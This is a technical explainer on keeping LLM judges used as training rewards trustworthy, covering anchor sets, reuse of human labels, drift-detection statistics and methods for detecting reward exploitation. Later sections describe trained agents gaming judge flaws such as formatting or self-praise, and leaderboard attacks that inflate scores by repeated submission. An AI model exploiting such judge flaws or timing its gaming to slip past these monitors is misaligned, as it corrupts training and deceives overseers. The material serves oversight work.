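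The judge may also have seen public datasets during training. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested for this by giving judges the first 150 words of an essay and comparing their continuations with the original. None of the 22 combinations of judge and dataset showed suspicious overlap, but the test is weak and can detect only word-for-word memorisation. New, private items are safer, although even a private set gradually becomes less useful with repeated use. Labels can also go out of date if the team changes its mind about what good work is, and people then need to relabel the items.

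### Which statistic to track

The mean gap is the simplest statistic and gives the direction and size of a shift. It can look normal when large changes cancel out, and can mislead when a judge stops distinguishing between items. After the Mistral replacement, the judge gave nearly every proposal the same score, while still writing a different rationale for each. The mean gap made this look like a moderate increase in leniency. Zhang and Yang therefore also check the most common score, and advise against using a new judge that gives more than half of the anchors the same score.

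Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the items matches people's. A constant change in strictness doesn't affect it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the correlations between 12 judges and the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000.

A team can also compare the judge's new ranking of the items with its old one, if it knows how much the ranking varies by chance. Zhang and Yang had the same judges score the proposals twice and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82. Replacing the judge lowered τ to 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma.

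GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, so for an agent trained with it, the order of the judge's scores for outputs to the same prompt matters more than their average. The anchor set should therefore include several labelled outputs for at least some of its prompts.

Chance-corrected agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, compares the observed rate of agreement pₒ with the rate pₑ expected by chance:

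κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is low for a judge that agrees with people only because almost everything passes. But when most ratings fall in one category, pₑ approaches pₒ and kappa becomes erratic. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

Kappa also gives equal weight to accepting bad work and rejecting good work (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*). Suppose an anchor set has 50 good items and 50 bad ones. The old judge accepts 30 good items and 10 bad ones, and the new judge accepts 40 good and 20 bad. Both judges have an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0.40, but the false-positive rate has doubled from 20% to 40%.

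The false-positive rate is the most direct measure of how much undeserved reward a judge will give. It is calculated only from the bad items, so it doesn't count good work that the judge rejects. With 50 bad items, an estimated rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The rate also depends on how bad the items are, so the set needs plausible failures as well as obvious ones.

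### How many items to label

Suppose a team scores the same n anchors before and after a possible judge change. Let s be the standard deviation of the change in each item's score. The average change then has a standard error of s/√n, and the smallest shift that the team has an 80% chance of detecting is:

δ = 2.8 × s / √n

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which gives a two-sided test a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which gives it an 80% chance of detection. If s is 0.25, 50 items are enough to detect a shift of about 0.10, and 200 items are enough for a shift of about 0.05. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many items, so detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 1,225.

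With this value of s, 200 anchors would probably be enough to detect the new model's shifts of 0.06 to 0.07 in Li's table, but not its shift of 0.022 on coherence. About 20 would be enough to detect the stricter prompt's shift of −0.152 on helpfulness.

The number of items needed depends heavily on s. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, s was between 47 and 104 points out of 1,000, or about 0.05 to 0.10 on a 0–1 scale. It was this low partly because each score was the average of three calls to the judge. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Tracking kappa instead gave only a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift from 20 essays. A team can estimate s for its own task by scoring a pilot set with two versions of the judge.

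The formula assumes that the team compares each item's new score with its earlier one, but Li compares each new gap with the average baseline, so differences between items add noise. Detection also depends on the number of re-scorings. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, Li's test detected the new model in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring per five outputs, it detected the new model in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR.

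### A change confined to one topic

If the judge's scores change on only one topic, the pooled average moves by that change multiplied by the topic's share of the anchors. Suppose 200 anchors cover ten topics equally, and a new judge scores chemistry summaries 0.20 higher but scores the other nine topics as before. The pooled average rises by only 0.02, well below the 0.05 that can be reliably detected with 200 anchors.

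Analysing chemistry separately keeps its shift of 0.20 from being diluted by the other topics, but leaves only 20 items. With s at 0.25, the smallest shift a single test on 20 items can detect is about 0.16. Testing all ten topics requires a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This raises the smallest detectable shift to about 0.20, so 20 items per topic are only just enough.

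Changes in opposite directions are even easier to miss. In Zhang and Yang's Gemma comparison, the shifts on weak and strong proposals offset each other, so the average change across the pool was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Li's anchor test keeps the criteria separate but pools the topics because, Li reasons, most judge changes affect every topic. Li acknowledges that the test is weaker when a change affects only one. In Li's separate monitor for product quality, a version that pooled all topics never detected a slight fall in quality in a single topic, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the outputs. A version that tracked each topic separately detected the fall with the same amount of scoring.

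## Reusing the same human labels many times

An anchor set can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a judge's prompt, tests each against the same 500 human accept-or-reject labels, and keeps the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 80%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If their errors are also independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average. The extra 3.3 points are luck on these 500 items and won't recur on new ones. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, in which decisions based on a test set's scores gradually fit the judge to that set's items.

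### Monitoring and selection

Re-scoring the same anchors does little harm until a team uses the scores to make decisions. If the team re-scores them every week and only records the results, no information about the items reaches the judge or the agent, and the hundredth result is as trustworthy as the first. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists several uses that do cause harm, including tuning a model's settings, deciding when to stop, and choices that analysts make during their work. For a judge, the equivalents are choosing which version to keep, editing a prompt until agreement improves, and ending a run when the scores look best.

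Responding to an alarm can turn monitoring into selection. Suppose the anchor gap shifts and the team rewrites the judge's prompt until the gap on the same anchors returns to zero. The team has then fitted the prompt to those anchors, and the gap on other outputs may remain. The anchors can still detect later changes in the judge, but they no longer give a trustworthy estimate of how well it agrees with people.

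### The worst case for 500 labels

If the team fixes all its judges before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε is at most:

2k × exp(−2nε²)

Here k is the number of judges and n the number of labels. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for one judge, and the union bound adds up the chances for all k. With 500 labels and 95% confidence, ε is 0.06 for one judge, 0.08 for 20 and 0.10 for 500. Testing more judges therefore increases ε only slightly, as long as no score influences which judge is tested next.

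Once scores do influence the next judge, this calculation no longer applies. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far an unscrupulous competitor could push a score:

1. Submit k random sets of answers for the test items.
2. Keep those that score above 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of the ones kept.

Each set that survives step 2 matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote's score rises above 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), although it would still be right only half the time on new items. With k = 20 submissions and n = 500 labels, √(k/n) is 0.20, but this leaves out a constant factor, and the attack would gain only about 0.05. After 500 submissions, it would gain about 0.2.

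A counting argument in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts an upper limit on the error. An exact accuracy on n items can take n + 1 values, so a team with a fixed strategy could arrive at any of (n + 1)^(k−1) judges by its last test. Applying the union bound to all of them gives an error of at most 0.35 for 20 judges, at 95% confidence. The figure of 0.20 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, between the error this attack achieves and the limit for any strategy.

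### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that tests judges on a holdout set while revealing little about it. The team also needs a second labelled set, which it may inspect freely and use for tuning. It chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each new judge, compute its average accuracy on the tuning set and on the holdout.
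3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, report the tuning average.
5. If the difference is above it, report the holdout average plus noise, subtract one from the budget, and redraw the noise from step 1.
6. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 0.04, if a judge scores 86% on the tuning set and 84% on the holdout, the team will usually receive the answer 86%. If a judge scores 90% and 81%, the team will receive an answer near 81%, which uses one unit of the budget. The team therefore receives a holdout score only when the tuning score was misleading. Because of the noise, replacing any single holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. This limits how closely the team can fit a judge to particular holdout items.

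The formal guarantee requires far more labels than a judge team will have. For 20 judges, a budget of one and an error of at most 0.10 at 95% confidence, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.1 million labels. Most of that comes from a constant of about 1,500 in the proof, so the method may work with fewer, but with 500 labels it is a heuristic with no guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best score so far matters. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. Small gains, which are often luck, therefore reveal almost nothing about the human labels. With a step of two points and a best score of 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for a judge that scores 81%, and 84% for one that scores 84%.

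Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the reported score can improve only a limited number of times. This limits the number of possible histories, and the union bound can then cover all of them. For a step η, the chance that the reported best score is wrong by more than ε + η is at most:

exp(−2nε² + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1)

A smaller step makes the reported score more precise but allows more histories. For 500 labels, 20 judges and 95% confidence, the best step is about 0.12, which gives a total error of 0.39. That is worse than the 0.35 for reporting every score exactly. Guaranteeing an error of 0.10 would take about 28,000 labels. The Ladder gives a better bound when there are many submissions. With 500 judges, its bound rises only to 0.44, while the counting bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

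The Ladder held up well against the majority-vote attack in an experiment with 4,000 labels, but it can fail on small sets. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated 120 cases, about 40 of them in the leaderboard set, with no real relationship between the 1,000 features and the outcome. The attack built a model over ten rounds, each time adding the feature that had last improved the reported score. By the end, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, while the expected error on new cases was about 1. The attack needed nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would have stopped it.

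A second version of the Ladder is more useful to a small team. It sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new judge and the previous best on the same items. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of 500 items, the standard error is 1.4 points, so smaller gains don't count as improvements. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it assumes the new judge doesn't depend on the items.

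### Reporting only pass or fail

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose revealing only whether a hypothesis passes. For judges, whoever keeps the holdout might report only whether each one reaches 80% accuracy. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the team could have produced the same sequence of judges by assuming that each had failed. The sequence is therefore in effect fixed in advance, and the 0.08 bound applies if testing stops at the first pass. If the team continues, 20 answers can form about a million different pass-fail sequences, and the bound rises to 0.13.

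| What the team sees, with 500 labels and 20 judges | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Any scores, with all judges fixed in advance | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, with no early stop | 0.13 |
| Every exact score | 0.35 |
| The Ladder's best score so far | 0.39 |
| Thresholdout's answers | No guarantee at this size |

Simply limiting what is reported therefore gives a small set of labels better guarantees than either of the more elaborate algorithms. But the team doesn't learn how accurate the successful judge is, so it needs other labels to measure that.

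### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Ordinary reuse has caused much less overfitting than these bounds allow. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle's machine learning competitions as clear evidence of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public leaderboard scores with private test scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. But it found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. The exceptions usually had non-random splits or very small test sets, including one with 209 public items and another with 400, which is about the size of many anchor sets.

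In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Models' accuracy fell by 11–14 points on ImageNet and 3–15 on CIFAR-10. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the old items. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

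The effect is mild partly because models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Twenty similar models therefore provide fewer than 20 independent chances of getting a high score by luck. Versions of one prompt running on one model are probably even more alike, which would make the 3.3 points in the opening example an overestimate.

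In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. In each run, they trained 30 randomly chosen configurations of a model, then compared picking the best on the test set with picking it on separate data. The inflation was 0.1–0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0–1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset of sentence pairs, while the ranking of models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same configuration in almost half the runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harm from overfitting to the selection data in about 60% of tuning runs.

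These results apply only partly to judges. Random search doesn't use earlier scores, as Fregonara and colleagues point out, but a person or program rewriting a prompt does. Accept-or-reject labels also have only two classes, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder with many classes.

Evidence from language-model leaderboards is less reassuring. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test several private versions and publish only the best one's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the real leaderboard, even submitting several copies of the same model could bring an advantage. The votes were new, so fresh labels alone don't prevent selection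 from inflating the best score. The winner needs another test on labels that were not used to choose it.

Reporting several criteria makes a test set easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When they saw only new best overall scores, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95% when they saw each rule's score on every task, unless an earlier rule was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They did not determine how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

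For a team comparing a dozen similar prompts, inflation of one to three points is therefore more plausible than 20. An automatic optimiser that tests thousands of prompts on 300 items, with separate scores for several criteria, resembles the attacks much more closely.

### Dividing, reporting and replacing the labels

A team can avoid most of this by using different labels for different purposes. Of 1,000 labelled items, it might put 500 in a tuning set, 300 in an alarm set and 200 in a sealed set. It can read the tuning items and edit the judge's prompts against them as often as it likes. It uses the alarm set to track changes in the judge, but not to guide repairs. After an alarm, it repairs the judge using the tuning set, then checks it once against the alarm set. It opens the sealed set only to estimate the final judge's accuracy, which 200 items can measure to within about 5.5 percentage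 points if it is near 80%. The team should split the items at random but keep all outputs for the same prompt in the same set, because tuning on one output can reveal information about the others.

Someone outside the judge team can hold the alarm and sealed labels and return only "pass" or "fail". If there are several criteria, the team should choose the weights before testing and receive one combined result.

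With a log, a team can tell afterwards how much a label set has influenced the judge. Each entry records the judge version, the set, what the team saw and what it decided. The log includes discarded versions, because the k in the bounds above is the total number of versions tested. A score of 84% is weaker evidence for a judge that was the best of 40 than for one that was the only judge tested.

Eventually the team needs new labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one for tuning. But replacing a whole alarm set at once would make new scores incomparable with earlier ones, because even carefully matched items can differ in difficulty, as Recht and colleagues found. Replacing part of the set at a time, with an overlap, avoids this.

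Suppose a team replaces the 50 oldest items in a 200-item alarm set every three months. On the day of the change, the same judge scores both versions of the set. If its average score on the old version has risen by 0.04 since the start, the team records that rise and uses the judge's average score on the new version as the new baseline. If the average later rises by 0.03 from that baseline, the total rise is 0.07, even if the new items are harder than the old ones. The total becomes less certain with each replacement, because each stage measures the change on a different sample. The team shouldn't change the items and the judge on the same day unless the old judge can still score both versions.

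Human standards can also shift between rounds of labelling. The people who label the new items can check for this by relabelling some of the retired ones without seeing the original ratings. If they rate those items 0.03 lower on average than the first raters did, a new gap of 0.03 between judge and labels may reflect the raters' stricter standards.

The replacements most comparable to the original items come from a reserve that the team labels at the start and leaves unopened. But these early outputs will resemble the current agent's work less over time, so some new items should come from recent outputs. How soon items need replacing depends more on their logged uses than on their age. An alarm set used only for monitoring can stay in use for years if its items remain relevant, while one that has helped to choose several judges may need replacing within a month.

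## Statistical tests that decide when a score stream has drifted

An alarm set or a reference judge produces a new score at every checkpoint, and that score varies a little even when nothing has changed. A sequential test is a rule for deciding, as scores arrive, when a movement is too large or too persistent to be noise. A good test rarely raises false alarms and detects real changes quickly, but raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms also delays detection.

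### Which numbers to test

Drift tests should use the gap between the training judge's score and a human label, not the judge's average score. The gap should stay level as the agent improves, provided the judge's average error stays the same. The average score should rise as the agent learns, so testing it for change would raise an alarm even if the whole rise reflected better work.

This gap responds to both judge change and exploitation when measured on the agent's current outputs, but only to judge change when measured on the anchor set. The gap between the training judge and a reference judge is also worth testing, although it can widen harmlessly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as reducing a complicated system to a sequence of numbers and testing that sequence, and adds that no single number suits every system.

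### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. If the team runs it on fresh data at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and at 50 checkpoints it is 92%. This chance grows more slowly when the tests use overlapping data, because their results are less independent.

Li measured the effect with a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the standard industry practice. After every new score, the test compares the average of recent anchor gaps with the baseline. Each simulated stream had 1,200 product outputs and one anchor score for every five outputs. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams.

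### CUSUM

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control. It adds up small deviations, so a persistent shift triggers an alarm even if no single reading looks unusual. To detect a rise in the gap g, the team updates a running sum C at each checkpoint:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − b − k)

Here b is the baseline gap and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the shift the team wants to detect. The test signals drift when C reaches a threshold h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall.

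Suppose the baseline is 0.05, the allowance 0.025 and the threshold 0.2. While the gap stays at its baseline, each checkpoint subtracts 0.025 on average, which keeps the sum near zero. If the gap rises to 0.10, each checkpoint adds 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, and the sum reaches 0.2 after eight checkpoints. A single noisy reading of 0.12 adds only 0.045, and two baseline readings cancel it.

The false-alarm rate depends on the noise. If each checkpoint averages the gaps on 25 items, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05. This chart then raises a false alarm about once every 340 checkpoints, and its expected delay is still about eight checkpoints. With 100 items per checkpoint, the noise halves, so the team could halve the allowance and the threshold without causing more false alarms. The chart would then detect the same shift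 in just over three checkpoints.

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. The statistics software company JMP publishes average delays for a chart with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations, which would be 0.025 and 0.25 here. The chart tests for shifts in both directions and raises a false alarm every 465 checkpoints on average. Its average delay is four checkpoints for a shift of 0.10, about ten for 0.05, 38 for 0.025, and 139 for 0.0125.

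Exploitation often develops gradually. If the gap widened by 0.002 per checkpoint, the chart with a threshold of 0.2 would raise an alarm after about 27 checkpoints, by which point the gap would have grown by 0.054.

### Page–Hinkley

The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM for a team that doesn't know the baseline. It replaces b with the average of all the gaps so far, ḡ, and measures how far the sum has risen above its lowest point:

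mₜ = Σ (gᵢ − ḡᵢ − k), with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) reaches h

Page–Hinkley's running average absorbs part of the change, which makes the test less sensitive. With the same allowance and threshold as before, and ignoring noise, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 after 100 stable checkpoints triggers an alarm in nine checkpoints instead of eight. If the rise comes after only five checkpoints, the average catches up too quickly for the test to trigger an alarm at all. Page–Hinkley therefore suits runs with a long stable period, and may miss exploitation that begins early.

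### ADWIN's adaptive window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither a known baseline nor a fixed window length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a window of recent values that grows while the average is stable and shrinks when it changes. After each new value, ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than ε, it signals a change and discards the older values:

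ε = √[(1/2m) × ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, and n is their total. The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but false alarms can still accumulate over a long run. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) compares the difference with ε, while *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) compares it with 2ε, so a team should check which version its software uses.

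ADWIN's formula assumes values between 0 and 1. Gaps can range from −1 to 1, so they must be rescaled, which halves a shift of 0.05 to 0.025. With δ at 0.05, detecting that shift takes about 24,000 values on each side of the change, because ε allows for the noisiest scores possible. A version that uses the observed variance needs about 2,300 on each side if the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25. Collecting that many is feasible when two judges score hundreds of outputs at every training step, but not with a few hundred human labels. ADWIN discards old values after an alarm, so the team must store the original baseline separately to measure total drift.

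### Betting against an unchanged judge

An e-process measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that something has changed. In Li's version, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each anchor is re-scored. Li first converts each gap to a 0–1 scale:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of zero becomes 0.5. When the bet is that the judge has become stricter, each new score multiplies the gambler's money by:

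e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here q is the baseline average of g and λ is the size of the bet. With q at 0.5 and λ at 1, a g of 0.40 multiplies the money by 1.10 and a g of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.90. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. The gambler may use all past scores to choose λ but must choose it before seeing the next score. Li bets more when the past gaps have shifted consistently in one direction, up to a cap that keeps the money from becoming negative.

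By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm threshold of 10 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 10% over the whole run, however often the team checks. Li bets in both directions on each of HelpSteer2's five criteria, making ten bets, so the threshold rises to 100 to keep the total chance at or below 10%. If the judge became 0.20 stricter and every value of g were exactly 0.40, a gambler who kept λ at 1 would reach 100 after 49 scores.

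Losses before a change slow the test down. If the gambler's money has fallen to 0.2, it must grow 500-fold, which takes 66 scores at the same rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting new bets throughout the run. As *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains, one can either add up the winnings from every starting point or use a CUSUM-like reset. In the second version, a gambler whose money has fallen below 1 begins again with 1:

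Mₜ = eₜ × max(1, Mₜ₋₁)

An e-detector with a threshold of 100 runs for an average of at least 100 scores before raising a false alarm, but it will almost certainly raise one if monitoring continues for long enough. It therefore suits indefinite monitoring where the team can tolerate an occasional false alarm. If any false alarm during a run would cause serious problems, a plain e-process is a better fit.

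### Li's comparison of the detectors

Li ran the rolling z-test, Page–Hinkley and the e-process on identical streams of anchor scores. The judge changed after 300 of the 1,200 outputs. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using 60 separate streams with no judge change, aiming to limit false alarms to 10%. Each cell below gives the HelpSteer2 result, then the TL;DR result, each from 60 runs.

| Test | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the new model | Detected the stricter prompt | Median delay for the new model, in outputs |
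|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 555 / 550 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 498 / 555 |

The z-test's short delays are misleading. In 16 HelpSteer2 runs and 10 TL;DR runs, it raised an alarm before the judge changed, and those runs account exactly for its missed detections. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low, but on HelpSteer2 it detected the new model no more often than it raised alarms on unchanged streams. The e-process was the only test that detected this subtle change reliably without many false alarms. Its 97% detection rate on HelpSteer2 probably reflects two early false alarms, since Li's main experiment counted all 60 runs as detections.

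The e-process was still slow. Its median delay was 498 outputs, or about 100 anchor scores, and a training run would have used the changed judge for its rewards during that time. For an artificial shift of −0.25, the delay fell to 120 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 140 on TL;DR. The comparison covers only one Page–Hinkley setting, and the test might have detected the new model more often with a different allowance.

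### Deciding whether the judge or the product changed

Li's full monitor runs an anchor test, which checks whether the judge has changed, alongside a product test, which checks whether the quality of current outputs has fallen. For the product test, a cheap judge scores every output and the expensive judge scores a sample (30% in the main set-up). If the judge becomes stricter, it gives even good outputs lower scores, which can trigger both alarms.

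A *guard window* of W outputs gives the anchor test time to catch up:

1. If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
2. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within W outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
3. If the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so by the end of the window, the verdict is "system".

Suppose the product alarm sounds at output 900 and the anchor alarm at output 1,100. A window of 300 outputs includes both alarms, so the verdict is "judge". If the window is only 50 outputs, it ends before the anchor alarm sounds. The verdict is then "system", and the team may withdraw a product that has nothing wrong with it.

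The anchor test must therefore collect evidence quickly enough to raise an alarm before the product test raises one. When Li made the judge 0.25 harsher and used 200 anchors, with one score per five outputs, the monitor correctly attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs. With 50 anchors and one score per 20 outputs, the anchor alarm took a median of 420 outputs instead of 120, and the product alarm usually came first. The monitor then wrongly attributed the drift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. Scoring more often with the expensive judge made this worse, because the product test used the changed judge's scores and so raised its mistaken alarm sooner.

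A wider window also reduces errors. With the stricter prompt and the full anchor set, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs when the window was 50 outputs, 18 when it was 150 and 10 when it was 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores further, the errors fell from 5 to 1 to 0. The anchor test's 10% limit on falsely detecting a change in the judge covers the whole run, so waiting longer doesn't weaken it, but it does delay the response to a real fall in quality.

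If the judge and the product both change, the verdict is still "judge", so the team must repair or replace the judge before it can assess the product. In half of the 120 runs above, the product had also become worse. The switch to the more lenient new model is a weaker test of the rule, because the product test checks only for falls in quality and a judge that raises scores can't trigger it.

In a training run, exploitation and a more lenient judge both make the training score too high. A team could adapt Li's rule by replacing the product test with a test for a widening gap between the judge's scores and human labels on current outputs. If that gap widens and the anchor gap doesn't, exploitation is the likelier cause. An anchor alarm would suggest that the judge has changed, but exploitation could also be occurring.

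### What the tests assume

Each test compares new readings with a baseline, so an error in the baseline can greatly change how often the test raises false alarms. In the CUSUM example, if the team sets the baseline 0.025 too low, every reading looks 0.025 too high. This cancels the whole allowance, and false alarms come about every 27 checkpoints instead of every 340. An error of this size is quite likely, since the average of 100 gaps with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.025.

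Li's baseline covers every anchor, so it is exact if the judge always gives the same item the same score. If the judge's scores for the same item vary, the team should average several scores for each anchor.

ADWIN and Li's e-process also require scores with known limits. Some reward models produce unbounded scores, so a team must cap or rescale them first, although a cap can hide drift.

The CUSUM figures above assume that noise is independent between checkpoints. This is doubtful in training, where the agent answers the same prompts at each checkpoint and may change little between them. If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further checkpoint, the variance of a long sum is triple what it would be with independent noise. The team can estimate the correlation from a stable period and raise the threshold accordingly.

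An e-process requires only that the expected value of the next gap equal the baseline whatever the earlier scores were, which is a weaker condition than independence. Drawing anchors at random with replacement satisfies this condition. Scoring them in a fixed order may not, because a run of items that the judge underrates would look like the judge had become stricter. The team would also need to choose current outputs at random for human labeling.

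The team should also choose the smallest shift worth acting on before setting the allowance and sample size. With enough scores, a test could detect a shift of 0.005, which might have no practical effect on the agent, while a harmful shift could go undetected for most of the run if there are too few scores.

### Finding the start of exploitation

Measuring a detector's delay requires knowing when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. As described earlier, it adds 0.5 to a clean judge's score whenever an output has a chosen feature. At each step, they recorded the average gap between the training score and the clean score, and the share of the highest-scoring outputs that had the feature.

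They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which both quantities, smoothed over five steps, reached their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, pairing gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common result as the official onset and used the earliest and latest results as its range.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset step | Range | Best log-reading agent's estimate |
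|---|---|---|---|
| Health: polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health: particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Instructions: particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions: particular format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health: self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Onset came earlier when the feature was already about as common in good outputs as in bad ones. Self-praise was less common in good outputs during the first 60 steps, and the agent took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The range for format is wide because the change was gradual, so there was no single moment for a detector to find.

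The last column comes from a language-model agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores, but not to the clean scores or the identity of the planted feature. It compares early and late outputs, hypothesizes what training has rewarded, measures how often that feature appears and searches for the step where it became common. The best version of the agent placed the onset within the range in four runs and five or six steps too early in the other two.

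Simpler monitors did worse. A language model that examined three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time, found no exploitation in three of the six runs. Showing it the training scores didn't help. In a development run with a different model, the log-reading agent compared only the beginning and end of training and placed the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

These results don't show that the agent can give an early warning, because it read each log after training had finished. The experiment also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained exploitation. Each run had only one planted flaw, whereas a real judge may have many subtle ones.

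### Stress-testing the judge's scores

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for exploitation by editing the outputs. They make five versions of an output with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make another five that keep the formatting but paraphrase the content or extract its key information. The judge scores all of them, and the test computes:

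G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

Each effect is the original score minus the average score of the edited versions, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A G above 0.6 suggests that the agent earned its score mainly through formatting. In one legitimate summary, the format effect was 0.08 and the content effect 0.15, so G was 0.35. In an exploitative one, the effects were 0.31 and −0.12, so G was 1.6. The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, but G falls outside that range when the content effect is negative.

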